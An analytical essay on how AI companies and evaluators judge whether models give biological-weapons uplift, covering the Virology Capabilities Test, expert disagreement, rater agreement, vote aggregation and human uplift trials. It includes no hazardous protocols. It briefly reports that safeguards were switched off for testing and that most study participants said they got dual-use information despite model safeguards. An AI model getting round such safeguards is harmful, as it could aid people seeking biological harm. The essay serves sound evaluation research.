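Scientists normally show puzzling results to colleagues. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the author, a virologist, recalls taking pictures and pages of laboratory notes to several people with experience of the same technique. An expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement with an AI company cannot show colleagues a model's answer in this way. An expert who has not signed one may still hesitate, because if the answer is dangerous, it should not spread.

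Reflection AI's trial shows how much can depend on a single grader. Twenty people without a science background each had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project, ten using Beam and ten using a rival model, Kimi K3. Seventeen of them scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user's 56 points made up about 85% of that group's total. If a different expert had given that plan 28 points instead, the group's average would have fallen to 3.8.

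The rubric omitted several key items so that it would not become a source of hazardous information. That was a sensible precaution, but it means that a plan could lack something essential without losing points. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot regrade the one plan that might lead them to disagree.

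As a partial solution, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company leave sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body alongside the company's own results. The independent body would also need experts from the same small pool.

### When the company pays the expert

Companies give several reasons for using outside experts and for keeping much of their work confidential. OpenAI says outside assessors help protect it against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one already believes. It pays them in money or subsidised computing. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI never ties payment to the results and reviews the assessors' drafts only to remove proprietary or risky information.

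Evaluators have their own reason to keep questions secret, since a published question soon stops being a good test. SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and gives companies only summary scores, so they cannot train a model to pass particular questions.

These reasons are legitimate, but they don't explain everything companies leave out. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that reports often omit details that seem harmless to publish, such as the range of possible scores or who questioned the model. Readers then have to trust a company that has a reason to test lightly, since a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delay. Ho and Berg suggest that outside evaluators may deserve more trust.

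SecureBio accepts company money for some of its assessments and discloses which ones. It refuses any payment that depends on the results and keeps control of its methods and conclusions. Companies can ask it to remove confidential business information before publication, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

Such rules address the fee for a single assessment better than they address an assessor's hope of being hired again. SecureBio licenses its tests to several leading AI companies, helps them with safeguards, and assesses their models. It also receives grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Government contracts and a multi-year philanthropic grant should make it less dependent on any one customer.

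SecureBio has still published findings unfavorable to a company. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of the model, tested with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in one hazardous task, whereas earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI before the launch, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The preliminary findings were due within days, and SecureBio delivered them on 30 October after getting access on 26 October.

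Government experts don't rely on AI companies for their pay, but they may still need a company's cooperation to test its models. Anthropic, for example, describes its testing with CAISI and the UK institute as voluntary.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Paying experts well and keeping them independent does not help if the model answers questions in their field better than they do. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) provides the best-known evidence that this has begun to happen. It measures help with practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment failed, whose answers are often not in any textbook.

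SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research to write questions for a test, and 68 experts contributed more than 500 from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. The test covers methods with dual-use potential but excludes some material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

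For a human baseline, virologists with internet access answered questions matched to the areas they considered their strongest, and averaged 22.1%. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Justen (2025) likewise found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that o3 did twice as well as the experts on the questions without images.

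Models have improved considerably since then. SecureBio has also revised the test to make it harder to pass with shortcuts, and Reflection AI ran the text-only part of the revised version on 13 models whose weights are public.

| Test-taker | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own fields | Original test | 22.1% |
| o3 (2025) | Original test | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Original test | 52.0% |
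| GPT-6.2 Astra (autumn 2026) | Original and revised tests | About 61% on each |
| Virologists | Revised test, text only | 21.1% |
| Beam (November 2026) | Revised test, text only | 52.0% |
| GLM-5.2 (November 2026) | Revised test, text only | 56.4% |

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outscore every virologist who had taken the test. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra excludes refused questions and comes from a version with the biological classifiers switched off, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary user can get from it. Beam and GLM-5.2 are available to download, and a company cannot put a classifier in front of a copy running on someone else's computer.

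The experts' scores understate how accurate they are. In the revised test, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has six statements. Someone who judges each one correctly 77% of the time will get the whole question right about 21% of the time (0.77⁶), which is roughly the experts' score. Someone who is right 90% of the time will score about 53%, close to Beam's score. This calculation assumes that mistakes on different statements are independent, which is not exactly true, but it shows how a modest difference in accuracy can become a large difference in score.

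### From a test score to a judgment of uplift

Judging a list of statements is much like grading a technical answer. If experts are wrong about a quarter or so of the statements in their own fields, one expert working alone will often misjudge a long answer, which is a good reason to use several. SecureBio's interpretation of the results also supports this. In that interpretation, each answer in the key reflects the agreement of a few virologists, which individual virologists were worse than expected at finding and models were surprisingly good at finding. The baseline did not include virologists working as a group, who might have done much better.

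But a judge of uplift must work out what a novice already knows, what they could find online, and which of their many problems would stop them first, and the VCT doesn't require any of this. A virologist who scores 20% may be better at it, after years of teaching students, than a model that scores 61%. Ho and Berg consider the VCT more informative than other public biology tests, but, like OpenAI, they think such tests are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it.

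Experts have also found weaknesses that the scores do not capture. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests. The staff who questioned it thought that it gave meaningful help even to experts, but that people were still necessary because its judgment and perspective were limited. This general impression from a few employees is weaker evidence than a test score, but it concerns abilities closer to those needed for judging uplift.

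Experts may also have blind spots about the models. In 2025, after finishing the VCT, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched them would make their work more productive. Almost all expected large gains, yet none was using language models at work. That has probably changed, but an expert who has never worked through a problem with a model will struggle to estimate how much one could help a beginner.

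As models improve, it also gets harder to tell whether they or the experts are right when they disagree. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently rejected the experts' answer. Anthropic had a related problem in a test of 99 bioinformatics tasks. According to The Decoder, up to five experts attempted each task, but 23 tasks remained unsolved. Anthropic could not say whether those were extremely difficult or impossible.

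Experiments can settle some of these disputes. The correct answers in Bio-Probe come from laboratory results, so a model can be right even when every expert would have predicted something else. For the most hazardous questions, however, nobody should run the experiment, so evaluators have to rely on experts' predictions.

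## Why experts disagree about the same answer

Experts can read the same text and reach opposite conclusions. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times investigation, drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations from scientists, some of whom had tested models for AI companies. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity and asked Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to respond.

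| Who | Verdict | User they had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Moritz Hanke, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Some strategies were "remarkably creative and realistic" | Not stated |
| Jens Kuhn, bioweapons expert | The logistical answers could help refine a plan | Skilled biologists |
| Gustavo Palacios, virologist at Mount Sinai | Doubted that amateurs could do the work, but worried about experienced people using AI | Both |
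| Google | The information was public and not harmful | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Plausible text is very different from what a person needs in order to act | Not stated |
| OpenAI | The answer it was asked about did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm | Not stated |

Some of these verdicts are compatible. Hanke described the quality of the ideas, while Palacios described the people who might use them. Kuhn and OpenAI commented on the same exchange and could both be right, because an answer can give a skilled biologist something to think about and still barely change the chance that a plan succeeds.

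Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who supplied many of the transcripts, thought a biologist could fairly easily adapt one of Claude's answers for harmful use, but Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed. Another scientist, who asked the newspaper not to name him, judged that an answer from a Google tool was partly wrong but would still significantly help someone with bad intentions.

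The article does not report how the seven experts split. Most of the transcripts came from people who were looking for dangerous answers, so they don't show how often a model gives one. The companies also have an interest in finding their own products safe.

### What the verdicts depend on

Google's biologists dismissed Esvelt's conversations because the information was already public. OpenAI made the same argument about ChatGPT's answers to a man in India whom police had accused of planning an attack. An evaluator could settle part of this dispute by giving people a search engine and a few hours, then checking whether they find the same material and recognise which parts are correct. The result would not settle whether the baseline should include other chatbots, which is a choice about what a company should answer for.

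Experts also imagine different users. Suppose an answer about watch repair reaches 1,000 trained watchmakers and 200,000 hobbyists, who each attempt one repair. It raises the watchmakers' chance of success from 40% to 70%, and the hobbyists' from 0.1% to 0.4%. An expert who pictures a watchmaker sees a gain of 30 percentage points, while one who pictures a hobbyist sees a gain of only 0.3 points. But because there are so many more hobbyists, they repair 600 extra watches and the watchmakers repair 300. For a harmful task, experts also need to know how many people in each group would try. That is a factual question, but there is little evidence on it because so few people have ever tried.

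Kuhn and Palacios also stressed different stages of the work. Kuhn said that experienced groups struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon. Palacios compared viruses to the finest clocks, and asked whether a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together. If a task has three stages, and each must succeed, the overall chance is:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

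If a beginner has a 90% chance of opening a watch safely, a 50% chance of then finding the fault and a 10% chance of then reassembling the watch, the chance of completing all three stages is 4.5%. An answer that guaranteed success at opening the case would raise that to 5%, while one that guaranteed reassembly would raise it to 45%. Similarly, two experts who disagree only about which stage of making a weapon is hardest will disagree about which answers are dangerous. Historical records and trials with harmless substitutes can test their beliefs, at least for the early stages.

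Experts can disagree about how much risk is tolerable, and no experiment can settle the question. Esvelt wants companies to withhold a wider range of biology and share it only with approved users. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, acknowledges that his own protein-design model could invent toxins, but sees "tremendous upside" in the technology. Two people could agree exactly on how much an answer raises the chance of a disaster and still disagree about whether the medical benefits justify it. Members of a US advisory board split over a bird flu paper in 2012, though they had all read the same manuscript. Training in virology helps with the facts in such a dispute, but it doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much risk the benefits justify.

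### Can a model pass on hands-on skill?

The longest-running factual dispute is about tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Experts who think this knowledge is essential tend to see a written answer as a small part of what a person would need.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues for this view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She notes that since the 1980s analysts have expected successive new technologies to make expertise unnecessary. Her main counterexample is a Soviet weapons plant in Kazakhstan that still needed five years to begin production after receiving samples and extensive protocols from the institute that had designed the weapon. The plant's staff closed the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local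 conditions took three of the five years.

She distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. A skilled person may do something essential without noticing it, as a watchmaker might hold her breath while placing a delicate wheel. A team can have knowledge that no single member has, and an organisation's habits can help or hinder learning. In her view, a chatbot's instructions contain none of this knowledge, and a beginner cannot tell which instructions are wrong. She also objects that most assessments stop at the first stage of a weapon's development, although each later stage needs different skills and brings new ways to fail.

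In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey reply that safety assessments rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier that may not exist. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they argue that "tacit knowledge" can be broken into separate abilities, and that a model might be able to give guidance on each one. Knowledge stops being tacit once someone has expressed it. For example, a watchmaker's "tighten it until it feels right" could become a measurement and a photograph of a properly seated screw.

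Brent and McKelvey's counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no scientific training but did complex chemical syntheses for a bomb. He learned largely from the internet and solved unexpected problems as they arose. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a biological test case and judged the guidance accurate. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they add that existing benchmarks overlook how much AI can help people who are already skilled. A Belfer Center assessment similarly holds that language models and open-source tools can substitute for know-how that once took decades to acquire.

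Neither counterexample is decisive. Workers at the Soviet plant were trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, decades before anyone could show an AI model a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what had gone wrong. In the Norwegian case, one determined amateur succeeded, but we don't know how many others failed without leaving a record, and explosives, unlike pathogens, don't have to be kept alive. Evidence that a model gives accurate instructions doesn't refute Ben Ouagrham-Gormley either, since she argues that even perfect instructions are insufficient.

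Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey focus on what a model can put into words, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this leaves out most of what matters. Evidence could help resolve the rest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe what scientists who use AI in their experiments can do and where they get stuck, while Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks that test whether a model can guide someone through each element of a difficult project. Both would be useful, but participants at a January 2026 meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned that tacit knowledge, uncertain data and differences between settings all make biology hard to measure.

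### How far apart the forecasts are

These disagreements also affect forecasts of overall risk. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% assuming that language models could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test.

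In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI had given half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025.

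Individual answers varied very widely around these medians. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey in which the same institute put a similar question to 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Respondents | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
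|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 1% |
| The 15 best at predicting a laboratory trial | 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.725% |

A quarter of the respondents put the risk at 1 in 20,000 or lower, and another quarter put it at least 200 times as high, at 1 in 100 or more. Some of the gap may have little to do with AI, because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

The second row of the table comes from a test of judgment in which respondents, before giving their final views, predicted how many novices would complete a set of laboratory tasks with and without language models. Even the best predictors gave estimates of epidemic risk that differed by a factor of about 70. Disagreement about what novices can do in a laboratory therefore explains only part of the spread. The rest presumably comes from different beliefs about motives, later stages and how an outbreak would unfold.

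The virologists' predictions were the furthest off. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 40% if they also had models, while superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The actual figures were about 7% and 5%. Subtracting the medians suggests that both groups expected a similar gain from AI, of 10 and 8 percentage points. The virologists' larger mistake was overestimating how many novices would succeed with the internet alone. People who have done a task for years may forget how hard it was at first, which makes it much harder to judge uplift. Because there were only 17 virologists, the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

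Experts underestimated how soon a model would match virologists on a written test and overestimated how much models would help novices with lab work.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, surveyed a smaller group in more depth. Six experts and five superforecasters read his draft analysis, spent about five hours on their estimates and gave a range for each quantity. Some of these ranges did not overlap, and one person considered almost impossible what another considered nearly certain. The ranges widened as the estimates required more assumptions about the real world, typically spanning a factor of 10 for the number of people with the relevant ability, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

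One of Righetti's questions split the respondents into two camps. He found that its wording had confused some of them, and he gave the answers little weight. Experts can appear to disagree about danger when they have only understood the question differently.

### How often experts give the same label

A reviewer of a single answer usually has to choose a label instead of a probability, although Marshall and colleagues describe the threshold of risk in biology as a gradient rather than a solid line. Published measures of how closely reviewers agree when labeling biological or chemical danger are hard to find, and the nearest figures come from harmless chemistry and from cybersecurity.

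*FREA* (2026) is a benchmark of whether proposed chemical reactions would work. Two annotators independently labelled 759 reactions and agreed on 77.9% of them (kappa 0.55), even with written guidelines and a factual question. Judgments of danger also depend on views about users and tolerable risk, so there is little reason to expect higher agreement on them.

In cybersecurity, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to measuring judgments of uplift. Three security experts rated 430 requests to demonstrate a software flaw by how much work would remain before someone could use a correct answer to cause harm. At level 1 of their four-level scale, an answer merely shows that the flaw exists, and at level 4 it needs little or no further work.

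| Measure of agreement between pairs of ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same level | 52.5% |
| The same level or one level apart | 86.8% |
| The same side of the line between levels 2 and 3 | 82.4% |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.651 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.521 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.615 |

The two kappas use the same ratings but weight small disagreements differently. Linear weights count a one-level difference a third as much as a three-level difference, while quadratic weights count it a ninth as much, which raises the score when most disagreements are small. A report that gives only "kappa = 0.65" therefore omits the weighting readers need to interpret it. Weidener and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.667 as the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, and these experts' agreement fell slightly short of it.

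Saebo and colleagues removed several causes of disagreement by telling the experts to assume that the answer was correct and contained no more than the request needed, and to ignore any purpose the requester gave. If the remaining work was hard to judge, the experts were to consider what kind of practitioner could finish it. Even so, more than one in six pairs of ratings fell on opposite sides of the researchers' line between safe and risky requests. The experts could also view a language model's score and reasons before voting, which may have made their ratings less independent.

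Unlike biologists, security researchers can safely test their labels. Saebo and colleagues gave AI models partial answers at each level and tested, in an isolated environment, whether the models could finish the task. On level 4 tasks, one model succeeded 15 out of 27 times without the partial answer and 26 out of 27 times with it.

High agreement can also come from easy cases. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), five language models sorted requests for working code from requests for knowledge. Their kappa was 0.775 on the collection with the most borderline requests and 1.000 on another. But in the second collection, all five models gave all 320 requests the same label. The agreement expected by chance is then also 100%, and the formula for kappa becomes zero divided by zero. The score of 1.000 is therefore no evidence of how the models would handle borderline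 requests.

### Combining the verdicts

An evaluator with several conflicting verdicts needs a rule for turning them into one. Majority voting is the simplest. If three judges are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If each judge is right 80% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. The gain shrinks when judges make the same mistakes, for example because they trained in the same field or share an assumption about novices. If three judges think alike in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right 84.8% of the time. If they always think alike, it is right 80% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy on difficult questions. If each judge is right only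 40% of the time, a majority of three independent judges is right about 35% of the time.

Virologists shared an overestimate of what beginners can do, and adding more virologists would probably not have corrected it. A superforecaster or a specialist in violent groups may therefore improve a panel of virologists more than another virologist would.

The most cautious rule is to flag an answer if any judge flags it. Suppose each judge misses 20% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones.

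| Rule | Dangerous answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Flag if any of three does | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Flag only if all three do | 48.8% | 0.8% |

Deferring to the most worried judge misses almost no harmful answers but flags almost half of the harmless ones. Larger panels produce more false alarms. With seven independent judges, the number The New York Times consulted, 79% of harmless answers would alarm at least one judge. A single alarmed expert on a large panel is therefore weak evidence that an answer is harmful, unless that expert noticed something specific that the others missed. When Weidener and colleagues combined labels from three language models, they took the majority label and chose the most restrictive one only when all three disagreed.

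Averaging uses more information than voting because it takes account of how strongly each judge feels. But different kinds of average can give quite different results on small probabilities. For forecasts of 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, the mean is 0.44%, largely because of the highest forecast, the median is 0.3%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.11%. An evaluator who chooses the method after seeing the forecasts can change the result by a factor of about four.

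*CyberDualEval* combines both approaches. The researchers use the level that most of the three experts chose, and if all three differ, they round the mean. Ratings of 1, 2 and 4 have a mean of 2.33, which rounds to 2 and counts as safe, although one expert thought the answer was almost ready to use. If one expert is uncertain and the others choose 2 and 3, the mean is 2.5 and the researchers round towards the most senior expert's rating, so one person decides whether the request counts as safe or risky.

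Structured discussion can address the reasons judges disagree. Judges first record their views separately, then exchange reasons and vote again. The *FREA* annotators settled 119 of their 168 disagreements by reviewing them together against the written guideline, and the other 49 were still pending. Discussion works well when one person has overlooked a fact or misread the question. But judges can also agree for worse reasons, such as deference to a senior colleague, so the separate first votes matter.

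In the follow-up by Parry and colleagues, 65 of the original respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Afterward, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell to 0.2%, and the spread narrowed noticeably. Because respondents saw the results and the forecasts together, it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from each.

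Discussion does not always resolve disagreement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, half of them superforecasters and half experts. They forecast alone, then after discussion within their own group, and then again in mixed groups. The superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about future biological catastrophes.

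Disagreements that remain after such a process may be about values, and no method of combining verdicts can find the right answer to those. Saebo and colleagues therefore let users of their benchmark adjust the threshold between safe and risky. The experts estimate how much work an answer would save, and whoever is responsible for the policy decides how much is too much. This works only if the evaluator records each expert's rating, not just the verdict "safe", along with the baseline and the user that the expert had in mind. Someone with a different tolerance for risk can then apply another rule to the same ratings.

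## Whether judgments on paper match what people can do

An experiment can settle some factual disputes between experts. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group an AI model and the internet and the other only the internet, and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

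Someone has to decide what counts as a good result in any trial. In a written trial, volunteers produce a plan or a set of answers, and experts grade it or compare it with an answer key. In a laboratory trial, volunteers do the work itself, and instruments measure whether it succeeded. Most published trials are written ones, which are cheaper and safer to run.

### OpenAI's 2024 study and its disputed statistics

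OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants had up to five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody could join the answers into a single plan. A specialist with a virology PhD scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second specialist confirmed the scores.

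With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students, though OpenAI noted that people with a model may simply write down more of what they find. None of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Researchers use such corrections because running many comparisons makes a false alarm more likely. If a model makes no difference and a researcher runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 must meet a threshold of 0.25%. This prevents most false alarms but also hides some real effects.

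Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was wrong here. He said it suits researchers who search many unrelated comparisons for anything that stands out, but OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy would have given a significant result.

Marcus has a good case on the main question, but some of his other evidence is weaker. He points out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening by luck. That calculation assumes the five results are independent, but the same people did all five tasks, so a few strong researchers in one group could have produced that result. He also notes that on one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a worrying score, compared with one of 25 without it. If those five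 people had been assigned to the two groups at random, a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 would occur about 17% of the time.

OpenAI itself said that in tests for dangerous help, missing a real effect may be far worse than a false alarm, which is an argument against a correction that makes misses more likely. But even a significant result would not have shown whether 0.88 points mattered. OpenAI said it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

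RAND ran a similar study at about the same time. According to Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 15 teams of three planned biological attacks, some with the help of a chatbot. Graders' scores did not differ significantly between teams with and without a chatbot, and the graders judged none of the plans likely to succeed. Partway through, the researchers added a team with long experience of language models, which scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. The researchers concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Walsh warned against treating either study as conclusive, since they measured plans or information and did not test whether anyone could carry out an attack.

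### Planning trials with stronger models

Written trials gave clearer results as models improved. In 2025, Anthropic asked volunteers to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days each. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

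Anthropic reported that people with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors. It contrasted this with a similarly designed 2023 experiment that found no significant difference. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is hard to interpret because, in a group of nine, one person's score can move the average by up to 11 percentage points. Ho and Berg also found the company's threshold for significant additional risk confusing. Anthropic had set it at five times the internet-only score, which was 25%, so a group would apparently have needed 125% to reach it.

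Anthropic ran two more written trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's report, people who used Mythos Preview to write a virology protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The worse result for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5 may only show that chance can easily move averages in trials like this by one error.

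### Novices on computer-based tasks

In a different kind of written trial, Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 57 participants answered questions or wrote code, and most tasks had answers that could be marked right or wrong. The eight sets of tasks included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI outscored the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

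The study was in effect two experiments. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most did a single long task, either with AI or without. The first design controls well for differences between people, but it means much of the evidence on written questions comes from only ten people. Most people doing written tasks were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a hard virology question when they had no AI.

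Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work despite the models' safeguards. This figure is self-reported and covers models from 2025.

### At the laboratory bench

In the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten novices try a harmless task twice, five with ChatGPT and five with only the internet, and used a mass spectrometer to check the product. On the first attempt, three people succeeded with ChatGPT and one without it. The paper reports that after the second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without it. But its description of the second attempts gives a total of only two for the internet-only group, so the final gap was either 20 or 40 percentage points.

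Scientists also advised participants who were stuck, which helped them continue but makes it harder to separate the AI's help from the experts'. The pilot revealed faults that a written test would probably have missed. An early version of the study used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and its instructions to volunteers often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The model in the final study did not have this problem, but its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

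Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to show a large gain, a problem Anthropic also had in its small 2024 laboratory trial.

The next trial was much larger and proved much harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site, a research non-profit, brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About four-fifths were undergraduates. Seventy-six could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

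The tasks used low-risk materials to represent the main stages of making a virus in a laboratory. Participants handed in samples under code names, and couriers mixed the two groups' samples before the assessors saw them. The researchers registered their main measure, completion of all three core tasks, in advance. This avoided a dispute like the one over OpenAI's correction, at least about the main result. The success rates for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

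| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Four people with AI and five with only the internet completed the core tasks (P = 0.759). The P value means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

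### What nine completions can rule out

One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the data are consistent with AI lowering it to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%.

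The researchers had assumed that more people would finish, 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group. A survey of experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. In both predictions, AI slightly more than doubles the success rate. The trial's results are consistent with a doubling, but too few people finished for the predicted success rates to be right. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four.

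With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from about 7% to 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes a very large effect unlikely. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. Models from mid-2025 appear to have provided much less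 than a fivefold uplift.

The AI group did get further through the work. When the researchers split the four later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones. The AI group also finished the cell task about six days sooner. Its higher success rate on that task narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059) but reached it (P = 0.025) when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. Leaving out the others can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates, and this was one of several comparisons, so the lower P value isn't much stronger evidence than the higher one.

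### Why written scores ran ahead

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two largest novice results and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The age of the models cannot explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both used the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

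The results are closer than they first appear, since the range for the written tasks begins at 2.63 times and the range for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62. Scoring also explains part of the difference. Graders usually give a written plan credit for each correct part, and the AI group in the laboratory also did better by that standard. It did worse on finishing the DNA task and on the strictest measure, which gives no credit for completing only two of the three tasks.

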